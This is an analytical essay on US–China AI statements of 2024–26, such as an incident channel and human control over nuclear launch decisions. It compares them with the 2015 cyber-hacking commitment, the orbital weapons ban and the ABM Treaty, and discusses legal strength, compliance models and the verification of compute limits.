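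Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve such talks, but he calls a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the "low-hanging fruit" was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. The Geneva talks had much the same aim and achieved little, but this time the governments also have a channel to set up.

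### The November round

Both September texts called for another exchange no later than November. Wallstreetcn reported that on 8 October Mao would not say when it would take place or whether senior officials would attend, and referred the question to the responsible Chinese department. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but a week later EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for the talks.

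UDN gave the date as 27 November and reported that the two teams had been preparing the agenda and the list of participants, online and in person, as part of the trade talks. This is a single report, and it is unclear whether the round took place on that date or whether it had produced any results by early December.

The trade talks, which rest on the same framework of presidential agreements, moved more visibly. A working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The ministry called the exchanges "candid, in-depth, and constructive" and said they covered product regulation and market access. A similarly brief announcement about AI would be informative if it named the offices at each end of the incident channel or gave a threshold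 for using it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could put the military understanding in writing.

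## Three earlier agreements between rivals who disagreed about the reasons

Before they promised each other an AI incident channel, the United States and China agreed in 2015 to set up another hotline as part of a deal on hacking. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union made treaties that banned nuclear weapons in orbit and limited missile defences. In all three cases the governments agreed on a rule, but it is doubtful how far they agreed on the reasons for it.

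### The 2015 commitment on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington, each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking if the aim was to give companies or industries a competitive advantage. The promise covered trade secrets and other confidential business information. The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) both contain the promise in the same words.

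This was a political commitment, like the AI statements, but more exact. It specified a forbidden act, who must not commit it and for what purpose. It did not cover ordinary espionage, which both governments meant to continue. Hackers whom American officials traced to China had recently taken the data of more than 20 million people from the US government's personnel office. Bing noted in *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement* that the deal contained no promise to stop that kind of spying.

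Washington wanted the theft of business secrets to end. *A New Old Threat*, by Segal and Laskai, cites an independent commission's estimate that stolen intellectual property cost the American economy more than $300 billion a year, and that China was responsible for 50 to 80 per cent of the theft. Beijing most urgently wanted to avoid punishment. That summer, news reports suggested that Obama was ready to impose sanctions on Chinese state-owned companies and senior officials, which would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate.

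The two governments had little shared doctrine behind the rule. American officials expected every state to steal missile designs, but objected when a state stole a company's plans and gave them to a competitor. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Attribution, Proxies, and U.S.-China Cybersecurity Agreement*, Adam Segal wrote that he and other outside analysts had long thought China made no such distinction. On this view, both kinds of theft added to national power, and state ownership of companies made public and private gain harder to separate.

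*Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace* (Harold, Libicki and Cevallos, 2016) found a wider disagreement about rules. It argues that Washington tends to see an international norm as a neutral rule that protects everyone, while Beijing tends to see it as a reflection of who has power. After North Korea hacked Sony Pictures, for example, the United States wanted to punish North Korea as a warning to all states, while China saw a minor incident in a complicated relationship with a neighbour. The Chinese experts and officials interviewed for the study in May 2015 rarely bothered to deny that their country spied for commercial gain. They saw talks mainly as a way to soothe American irritation.

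Beijing later made similar promises to Australia, Canada and Britain, and accepted a G20 statement against commercial hacking. Segal and Laskai describe this as embracing the American distinction, though it may also show that repeating the promise required little of Beijing.

The 2015 text called for ministers to meet by the end of the year and twice a year after that. They first met on 1 December, on schedule, according to the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). They held a second meeting in June 2016 and a third that December. By then the two sides had a regular status report on criminal cases and were proposing to exchange malware samples, according to the Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). They also welcomed the launch of the hotline, more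 than 14 months after promising it, and recommended meeting once a year from then on. In October 2017, under Trump, both governments reaffirmed the commitment, according to The Hill's *The US-China cyber agreement still matters, but it's not enough*.

The ministers reviewed how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help, but they had no procedure for checking whether either government was still stealing secrets. Beijing treated hacking as a police matter and refused regular talks between the two militaries, according to CSIS's *Moving Forward with the Obama-Xi Cybersecurity Agreement*, although American prosecutors had charged Chinese army officers with the thefts.

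Washington therefore relied on its own intelligence and on private security companies. Beijing felt at a disadvantage in detecting violations. When Harold and colleagues suggested that the two countries promise to leave each other's critical infrastructure alone, their Chinese contacts liked the idea but believed China could not catch the United States cheating. American experts were confident of catching China.

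The best-known public count came from FireEye, an American security company. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 262 successful intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that the company suspected of operating from China or supporting its interests. 182 of the intrusions hit American organisations. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) lists more than 70 active intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers had concluded that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

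But FireEye found the decline had begun in earnest in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. Its analysts pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, the public exposure of Chinese hacking since 2013, and American pressure, including the indictment of five Chinese army officers in May 2014. The count fell again just before Xi's visit, and the analysts suspected Beijing might have arranged this to avoid bad publicity. They called the agreement "one point amongst dramatic changes" that had been under way for years.

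FireEye could also count only the intrusions it detected. Suppose it detected half of them in 2014 but only one in ten in 2016, because the hackers had become stealthier. Then the 70 detected in 2014 would mean 140 real intrusions, and the five detected in 2016 would mean 50. Intrusions would have fallen by 64 per cent, not the 93 per cent calculated from detections alone.

American officials later accused China of breaking its word. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said he thought China was violating the agreement, though he added attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015. Beijing rejected the accusation. The next month American prosecutors charged two men they linked to a hacking group called APT10 and to China's Ministry of State Security. The group had allegedly broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and used that access to reach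 businesses in at least a dozen countries. Rosenstein, in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, called the hacking a violation of the 2015 commitment.

To show a breach, Washington had to establish that the Chinese government carried out or knowingly supported a theft, that the hackers took business secrets, and that the purpose was to help companies compete. The purpose is the hardest to prove. FireEye's analysts had seen hackers collect files on navigation technology, which could help an air force or an aircraft manufacturer. Rosenstein inferred a commercial purpose partly from the victims, many of whom worked in industries that Beijing planned to promote under "Made in China 2025". That is reasonable evidence, but some of those industries also interest the military.

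Outside experts disagreed about how strong the case against China was. According to Segal's *China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property*, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute concluded in 2018 that China was clearly or probably in breach of its agreements with the United States, Australia and Germany. But *Careful what you wish for*, an article on the institute's own commentary site, The Strategist, argued that there was fairly little evidence of an obvious breach of the deal's technical terms.

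Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of the hacking. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have used the deal to win credit for a shift it was already making from noisy army hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have kept the promise until Trump's tariffs and investment restrictions left it with little to gain from doing so. The APT10 charges favour the first explanation, because prosecutors dated the campaign against computer-management companies from about 2014, well before the tariffs. The promise may still have restrained some hackers for a while, since Joyce said attacks had fallen and had little reason to flatter Beijing. But China made the promise mainly to avoid sanctions, and that reason weakened after the summit.

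### Nuclear weapons in orbit

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit also began as a political commitment. In September 1963 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly that his government was ready to agree to a ban with the United States. The next day President John F. Kennedy called there for talks on keeping weapons of mass destruction out of space, and American officials said they had no plans to put any there. On 17 October the Assembly adopted resolution 1884, *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), welcoming the two powers' stated intentions and calling on all states to refrain from placing such weapons in orbit.

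At this stage the ban consisted of two parallel statements and a recommendation, none of them legally binding. That December the Assembly adopted the more general *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963) without a vote. It set out basic rules for space, including that no state may claim the moon, but left out the weapons ban.

In June 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft treaty on space. The American draft covered only the moon and other celestial bodies, but the Soviet Union wanted to cover outer space as a whole, and the United States agreed. Governments began signing the resulting Outer Space Treaty in January 1967. Its preamble, which SSI's *SPS International Agreements* reproduces, recalls that the General Assembly adopted the 1963 weapons resolution unanimously. Article IV turned that resolution's appeal to refrain into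 a legal duty not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way.

The United States relied on spy satellites to observe the Soviet Union, a closed country that had tried to outlaw them. Moscow dropped its demand for a ban in 1963, by which time it had spy satellites of its own. The two governments also disagreed about what "peaceful" use of space meant. American officials generally took it to mean non-aggressive, which allowed military satellites, while Soviet officials often took it to mean non-military. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty let them avoid settling the question, because it bans weapons of mass destruction from orbit without restricting other military uses there.

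The treaty does not provide for inspections of satellites in orbit. American officials supported the 1963 resolution because they thought their tracking systems could detect launches and follow objects in space. Radar can follow a satellite without revealing whether it carries a warhead. But a state that wanted to rely on such weapons would probably have to test them and launch many, which would be harder to hide.

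Governments may have accepted the ban mainly because bombs in orbit were not very useful. A satellite in a low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes while the Earth turns beneath it, so it passes near any one target only occasionally. Suppose it comes within range twice a day, for ten minutes each time. It can then attack the target during 20 of the day's 1,440 minutes, and a government would need at least 72 satellites to have one always in range. A missile in a silo is available all day. It is also cheaper to maintain, and its crew can reach it if something goes wrong.

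There is some evidence against this explanation. In November 1967, weeks after the treaty came into force, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union appeared to be developing a weapon that would enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit. It could approach the United States from the south, where there were few warning radars. Soviet planners evidently saw some military value in sending a weapon through orbit. American officials decided that the weapon did not violate Article IV, because it would not complete an orbit and the tests used no nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union later deployed it.

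The weapons' low military value made the ban easy to accept, but governments leave many poor weapons unregulated. This ban became law partly because each superpower wanted assurance that the other would not put bombs over its cities, where they would frighten the public even if they were inefficient. Both were also willing to use the UN, and they already wanted a treaty to settle other questions about space, so the ban could go into that treaty without a separate negotiation.

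No government is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit, but the ban is under strain. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites and might put it in orbit. Russia denied this, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban in Article IV. China abstained. Orbit is a more useful place for a weapon meant to attack satellites than for one meant to attack cities, so the old argument that nuclear weapons in orbit have little military value may no longer hold.

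### The ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences that both superpowers had already started to build. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It allowed each country two defended sites, with no more than 100 interceptors and 100 launchers at each. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that a country could not combine them into one regional defence. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site each. The treaty also banned ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

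The limit was too low for a national defence to work. If one side fired 1,000 warheads and each of the other's 100 interceptors destroyed one, 900 would still get through.

Each government checked the other's compliance using its own "national technical means", which included satellites and other remote sensors. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. A Standing Consultative Commission discussed suspected violations but could not punish them.

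Satellites were well suited to monitoring this treaty because missile defences need very large radars, which take years to build. The treaty required each country to place any new early-warning radar on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, where it could warn of an attack but would be badly placed to guide interceptors across the country. In 1983 American intelligence found the Soviet Union building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet government claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 it admitted that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it.

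An account in Russian Life (2008) describes the commission's work more favorably, reporting that in each case the United States raised, either the Soviet activity stopped or further information removed the concern. That is a generous description of Krasnoyarsk, where Moscow denied the breach for six years. But Washington could identify the violation from outside the Soviet Union and point to the rule it broke, and Moscow eventually stopped.

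Scholars disagree about why Moscow agreed to the limits. Some think Soviet leaders had come to accept mutual vulnerability, the idea that each side is safer if neither can protect itself from the other's retaliation.

In a 1992 article on nuclear arms control, the political scientist Emanuel Adler traced how this idea spread. American strategists and scientists developed it in the late 1950s, and some of them took it into government under Kennedy. At the Pugwash conferences and other private meetings, they also explained it to Soviet scientists, who passed it on to officials in Moscow. Adler called such a group an epistemic community, meaning experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and about what policy should follow.

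Joseph Nye of Harvard (not the Jamestown analyst of the same name) had made a more limited argument in 1987. He thought both governments had learned from experience and from each other, but unevenly. They came to share knowledge about how destructive a nuclear war would be and how easily they could lose control of a crisis. They agreed much less about which forces each side should build.

The public record offers some support for this reading. In 1967 Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, defended missile defences as a way to save lives and denied that they caused arms races. Five years later his government accepted a joint preamble stating that limiting such defences would help curb the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of nuclear war. That statement is close to a shared risk doctrine, though a government can sign a preamble without believing it.

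On the other reading, Moscow wanted to avoid an expensive race it might lose. The United States had better radars and computers, and it had decided to deploy a missile defence of its own. If an interceptor costs as much as a warhead and the defender needs two to stop each warhead, an attacker can cancel every two roubles spent on defence by spending one. A Soviet planner who did this sum would want to limit defences on both sides, even if he had no opinion on whether vulnerability keeps the peace.

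Soviet conduct after 1972 seems to fit this reading better. The Soviet Union deployed large missiles that each carried several accurate warheads and could threaten American silos, which the theory of strategic stability treats as dangerous. But the United States had begun deploying missiles with multiple warheads in 1970, so by the same test it had not accepted its own doctrine either.

The two readings are easier to reconcile if accepting vulnerability can mean accepting it as a fact. Soviet leaders may have concluded that no affordable defence would work, without thinking it was good to be undefended. This explanation requires fewer assumptions about their beliefs and explains the treaty about as well.

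Adler's account still helps explain how the negotiators could write such detailed rules. They needed much the same understanding of what a radar could do and why its position mattered. They could share that technical knowledge and still disagree about what makes nuclear war likely.

The treaty lasted almost 30 years, until the United States left it. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia the required six months' notice, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. He argued that the treaty prevented his government from defending the country against terrorists and hostile states that had a few missiles. Many American strategists still believed in mutual vulnerability with Russia, but the administration was now more worried about other countries. The American doctrine that had helped produce the treaty did not bind a later American government that saw a different danger.

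### What the US–China AI statements lack

The AI incident channel is most comparable to the 2015 hotline, since the two governments published nearly matching texts on each. The table covers the AI statements as a group, including the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons.

| | Commercial hacking, 2015 | Weapons in orbit, 1963–67 | ABM Treaty, 1972 | US–China AI statements, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
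| Rule | No state-backed theft to help companies | No weapons of mass destruction in orbit | At first 200 interceptors each, later 100 | Human control or involvement, and a channel for incidents |
| Main reason to accept | China wanted to avoid sanctions | Each feared the other's weapons | Each wanted to limit the other's defences | Each fears accidents and the other's mistakes |
| Shared doctrine | Very little | Little beyond the ban itself | Disputed | Very little |
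| Checking | Intelligence and private companies | Tracking from the ground | Satellites and a commission | None agreed |
| Legal force | Political commitment | Treaty from 1967 | Treaty until 2002 | Political commitment at most |

In 2015 Beijing knew it would probably face US sanctions if it refused a deal and might avoid them if it agreed. The chip controls do not work this way, because Washington has already imposed them and refuses to trade them for promises on safety, though Beijing may still hope to prevent new ones.

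The 2015 text was also more practical than the AI texts of September 2026. It named the ministries that would take part and set a deadline for the first meeting. The AI texts set a month for the next exchange, but they did not define an incident or name the offices that would run the channel. Even with the clearer plan, the hacking hotline took more than a year to start.

Outsiders could also partly check the hacking promise, because the victims were companies that hired firms like FireEye to investigate. A company whose network an AI agent has entered could do the same, so there might one day be a public record to compare with the incident channel's warnings. A promise about military decisions has no equivalent check, because there may be no one outside a general staff who can tell whether it lets software choose its targets.

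The two Cold War treaties avoided this problem by limiting physical objects. A satellite can photograph a radar, and a radar can track a satellite, but neither can show who made a decision. The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other to report honestly on missile defences, but they mostly did not need to because they could observe the defences themselves.

The orbital ban became law through the UN, a route the AI statements currently lack. In 1963 both superpowers endorsed the same UN resolution, and they later negotiated a treaty based on it there. Neither the United States nor China voted for the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, and the United States rejects the UN as a forum for setting rules on military AI. The two governments could still write a treaty by themselves, as Nixon and Brezhnev did, but the SI Dialogue is part of their trade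 consultations and has no public mandate to draft one.

The ABM Treaty also had a stated purpose, to prevent either side from building a national missile defence or the base for one. This helped when new equipment did not fit the 1972 categories. In the 1990s, the commission spent many sessions on the difference between banned systems and defences against shorter-range missiles, according to the narrative in FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972). The negotiators found the line hard to draw, but they could at least ask whether a new interceptor would help defend the whole country. American and Chinese officials have no such agreed purpose to consult if they disagree about what the Lima sentence means for AI in a missile-warning system.

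## What would turn these statements into binding limits

A signature would give the US–China statements on AI legal force, but it would not settle what they require or help either government check the other's compliance. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) measures the legal strength of an international commitment by its obligation, precision and delegation, any one of which can be present without the others. Obligation means the rule binds states under international law, so others can make legal claims against a state that breaks it. Precision means the rule makes clear what conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation means states have given a third party, such as a court, authority to interpret and apply the rule.

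Washington and Moscow accepted exact legal duties in their arms treaties but appointed no judge to rule on them, so those treaties rate high on obligation and precision and low on delegation. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of East–West principles on European security, rates high only on precision. Its signatories specified that it was not eligible for registration with the UN, to show that they did not intend it as a treaty.

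| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima sentence, 2024 | Low | Low to moderate | None |
| AI incident channel, 2026 | Low | Low | None |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Low, if it is a commitment at all | Low | None |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Low | High | Low |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low |

The last two rows are Abbott and colleagues' own ratings, and the first three apply their definitions. The Lima sentence is the most precise of the three because at least one event would clearly violate it, a machine launching a nuclear weapon without any person deciding to. The channel has no such case because neither government has promised to report any particular kind of event, so either could stay silent after a serious incident without breaking any commitment. Bessent's three versions of the Shenzhen understanding forbid different things,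 and without a published text, readers can't tell which is correct.

The US–Soviet treaties had no judge either, so the lack of delegation is probably not the main obstacle. Obligation would be the simplest to add, at least on paper, because the two presidents could sign the Lima sentence as a treaty and send it for ratification. The result might resemble Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which legally requires governments to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. Abbott and colleagues cite Article VI as an example of a vague treaty duty and note that many such duties are too general for anyone to assess compliance.

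Vague rules work better within a country than between countries. A domestic court can decide what "reckless driving" means, but the governments bound by an international rule usually interpret it themselves.

### A binding version of the Lima sentence

A treaty on human control over nuclear use might look roughly like this. The text is hypothetical, and neither government has proposed it.

1. Neither party shall launch, release or detonate a nuclear weapon except on the order of an authorised person.
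2. An authorised person is the holder of an office that the party has named to the other in advance.
3. The authorised person must give the order after learning of the event to which it responds.
4. No automated device, with or without AI, may give, change or confirm an order. Two people must check that the order is genuine, and a person must carry out the final step of the launch.
5. Before an authorised person acts on a warning, an officer must compare readings from two independent kinds of sensor, and must report which parts of the assessment came from software.
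6. A joint commission shall meet twice a year to answer questions about compliance and to revise the definitions.
7. A party may withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

Article 1 roughly restates the Lima sentence as a legal obligation. Article 2 specifies which human decides, which is awkward for both governments because an enemy could use a list of offices to choose whom to kill first. If China named only the chairman of its Central Military Commission, it could not lawfully retaliate once he was dead, and its no-first-use policy depends on being able to retaliate.

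Article 3 would outlaw a machine that fires when the capital is destroyed, but it would also outlaw some arrangements that keep a person in charge. British prime ministers, for example, leave sealed letters on submarines with instructions for the captain in case the government is destroyed. A captain who followed such a letter would breach a rule like Article 3, even though one human wrote the order and another carried it out. The drafters would have to allow people to follow advance orders while forbidding machines to do so.

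Article 5 covers the warning stage, which the Lima sentence leaves out. It is also the easiest article to obey in form only, because an officer who has one minute could glance at two screens and sign the report.

More precise rules are not always stricter. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 40. A speed limit of 55 is clearer but would not slow them down. Similarly, a military that now has four people check a launch order could cut the number to two and cite Article 4.

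Article 7 is modeled on a clause that first appeared in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and that most arms control agreements have copied. The clause lets each party withdraw if it decides that its supreme interests are in danger. Even a fully binding treaty therefore lasts only as long as both governments want to stay in it.

### When a limit enforces itself

Game theory gives a simple account of when they will. Suppose two governments have agreed to a limit, and that each year a government receives one of these payoffs:

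- T if it cheats while the other complies
- R if both comply
- P if both have abandoned the limit

A government gains more from cheating while the other side complies (T) than from mutual restraint (R), and more from mutual restraint than from no restraint (P). The other side discovers cheating after n years and then abandons the limit for good. Each government multiplies the value of next year's payoff by a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A patient government has a δ close to 1.

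A government that always complies receives R every year, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A government that cheats receives T for n years and P from then on, which is worth [T(1 − δⁿ) + Pδⁿ]/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

R ≥ T − (T − P)δⁿ

which rearranges to

δ ≥ ((T − R)/(T − P))^(1/n).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. The threshold then depends on how long cheating stays hidden:

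| Years before discovery (n) | Lowest δ at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

The discount factor also reflects how likely the agreement is to survive. If there is a 20 per cent chance each year that a new president or a crisis over Taiwan will end it anyway, δ cannot be higher than 0.8. At 0.8, restraint would hold if each side could discover cheating within three years, for which the threshold is 0.79, but not if discovery took four.

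The governments in this model don't have to agree on why the limit is a good idea. They can have different payoffs, provided each one meets its own threshold. In theory, an interest-based agreement can therefore support a binding limit if both sides can detect cheating soon enough.

The model is generous partly because it assumes the harshest possible punishment, in which the injured side never returns to the agreement. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) work through a similar model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent and have a discount factor of 0.95. If cheating brings two periods of retaliation, the countries can sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent. Even permanent retaliation sustains a cut of only about 37 per cent, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefits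 of the deal.

The model also assumes that a cheater keeps no advantage once the other side finds out, which may be wrong for AI. If several years of secret work put a country so far ahead that it still received a payoff of 3 every year after discovery, the threshold would rise to 1, and no amount of patience would be enough. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, similarly writes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that if a large lead in AI brings a durable and decisive advantage, the leading country has no reason to accept monitoring.

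### Promises that nobody wants to break

If T is lower than R, a government loses by cheating even if nobody finds out, so the limit needs neither detection nor punishment.

The Lima sentence seems to have been in this position in 2024, since neither government wanted to automate the decision. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither side's restraint depended on the other's, and that the diplomats had negotiated when and in what context to announce the policy, not whether to follow it.

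Compliance with such a promise reveals little about how the same governments would treat a harder one. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals by 75 per cent and finds that it makes no more mistakes than a rival district's orchestra. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

The depth of an agreement is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, much of US–Soviet arms control was shallow. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers in 1972, when the United States was not building any. The second SALT agreement allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent.

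Downs and colleagues were answering what they call the managerial school, a group of scholars who had found that states usually keep their agreements without any threat of punishment, and that most failures come from ambiguous wording, weak administration or changed circumstances. These scholars recommended consultation and technical help over sanctions. Downs and colleagues accept most of the findings but think compliance is high because states choose to make easy promises. They concede that a few later agreements, such as the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles, required substantial changes in behavior and had little enforcement, but they doubt that these prove much because the Soviet system was about to disappear.

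The managerial approach may still suit the incident channel. If Washington failed to warn Beijing about a runaway agent, the most likely reasons would be that a company had reported late or that officials had disagreed about what counted as serious. A better definition of a serious incident would help more than punishment. But a government might also stay silent to avoid embarrassment or to protect a secret programme, and consultation would do little to prevent that.

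A promise can also become more demanding without any change in its wording. The Lima sentence requires almost nothing of a government that has time to deliberate. If faster missiles or attacks on communications cut that time to a minute or two, letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons would become more tempting, and the same sentence would start to constrain governments. That is a reason to make it binding while neither side minds. However, either side could still use the withdrawal clause when the temptation arrived, and by then each would need some way to detect a breach.

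### What monitoring gives away

Governments could in principle detect most breaches by letting each other's inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments usually refuse because inspectors learn too much. For example, inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

A workable deal needs monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but does not reveal so much that the monitoring side would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. Suppose deterrence requires a 30 per cent chance each year of catching a cheat. If inspections become dangerous to the inspected state only when they are thorough enough to give a 60 per cent chance, any level between the two would work. If they become dangerous at 10 per cent, no level would work, even if both governments sincerely want the limit.

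Some limits don't require inspections because each side can watch the other from outside. Between the world wars, the naval powers restricted large warships without any inspections, since spies and newspapers could easily detect a battleship under construction. They failed to limit air and land forces. Civilian aircraft and factories could quickly switch to military use, so only inspectors could have verified compliance, and Britain would not admit them. Its stocks of war material had run so low that the Admiralty's political head spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop relying on British protection if it found out.

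Downs and colleagues, however, regard the same naval treaty as the arms agreement with the most compliance problems. They cite a Japanese cruiser that was 20 per cent larger than announced, and a historian's finding that the United States failed to detect most Japanese violations. Outside observers could apparently confirm that a ship existed but were much worse at measuring its size.

In Iraq before the 2003 war, the trade-off was about as severe as it can be. The office Saddam Hussein had told to hide his weapons programmes also protected him personally. Inspectors could not be sure the programmes had ended without examining that office, and Washington was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed inspectors to protect the regime, and that Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

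Better design can sometimes reduce the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In the second round of talks it proposed access to one production plant and a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were hiding incompetence more than military secrets. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

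### Inspecting a launch procedure

Human control over nuclear use depends on software and procedure, which an outsider cannot photograph. An inspector would have to see who can give the order, how crews confirm it, how long each step takes and which signals the warning system filters out. An enemy who wanted to prevent retaliation would want the same information, so the evidence of compliance is in the same place as the state's most dangerous secrets, as it was in Saddam's security office.

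Inspection would also not prove much. A state could demonstrate a system that waits for an officer's approval, then install a version that doesn't the next day, on the same computers in the same bunker.

Without inspectors, each government would have to rely on spies. The model can allow for this by replacing certain discovery after n years with a chance q of discovery each year. A cheat gains T − R this year and risks losing R − P in every later year, so restraint holds if

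qδ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R.

With the same payoffs as before, this comes to δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). If spies have a 5 per cent chance each year of learning that a rival has removed the officer, δ must be at least 0.95. Few US–China agreements have looked durable enough to justify a figure that high.

Article 1 of the hypothetical treaty would need little monitoring as long as neither government wanted to break it. Article 5 would need more, because both governments have reasons to let software speed up the assessment of warnings, and one that feared a first strike might want to skip the officer's comparison of sensors. A binding version would therefore be hardest to check in Article 5, the part that goes beyond what the two governments already do.

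Negotiators could try to make part of the procedure visible. A government might show on a retired launcher that firing requires two people to act at separate panels. This would demonstrate how that launcher works but reveal nothing about the software that feeds it. Negotiators could also limit something visible to satellites that creates pressure to automate, such as the number of missiles in vulnerable silos. But that would be ordinary nuclear arms control, which Beijing has long avoided.

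### Counting computing power

Limits on the computing power used to train AI models look easier to verify. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and each of its chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It would need about 290,000 chips to finish in 100 days. At one kilowatt each, they would draw 290 megawatts, about as much as a small city. A site like that needs power lines, cooling and deliveries of specialised hardware, all of which leave traces.

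In August 2026, Daley built a test case around a hypothetical agreement that would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. It would prohibit large runs that a government had not declared and opened to monitoring. AI companies and data centres would keep records that are hard to falsify. A jointly governed secretariat would compare these records with inventories of chips and could ask for access if the two didn't match. Both governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what would happen after one.

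The agreement would provide warning without capping anyone's AI. Both governments might want that if each expected the other to keep advancing and neither expected a small lead to become permanent. The agreement would still be a binding limit because it would forbid a specified act.

Most of Daley's article is about what could go wrong with such an agreement, and he doesn't claim that one is within reach. The same cluster of chips may serve a commercial product, an intelligence agency and a weapons programme. A monitor checking the size of a training run could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

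The inventories would be especially sensitive between Washington and Beijing. A full list of China's advanced chips would show American officials how well their export controls were working and which smuggling routes to close. Beijing could reasonably suspect that this was the inventories' main purpose. The American inventory would show Chinese officials how leading American companies organise their most valuable work.

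Better technology doesn't necessarily help. Jane Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that small satellites and AI can improve both the monitoring of an agreement and espionage. Daley applies this to records of chip use. Even a narrow report could reveal a company's schedule for its next model when combined with data on power consumption, hiring and publications. A government also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems might extract from records it hands over today.

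He expects these difficulties to make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more access. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, so no instrument could determine which was right. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

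Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. Monitoring equipment should separate information about whether a country is complying from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to confirm what the equipment collected and kept. The missile sensor of the 1980s did something similar. For AI, cryptography might let a chip prove how much computation it had performed without revealing what it was computing. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks of unrelated information in six narrow verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that the method would hold up against a hostile state.

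Timing is another difficulty. In the model, a delay of a few years was tolerable, but a training run lasts months, and anyone can quickly copy the finished AI model. If monitors discover the run only afterwards, they are too late to prevent the breach's main consequence. Daley therefore wants checks during training and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

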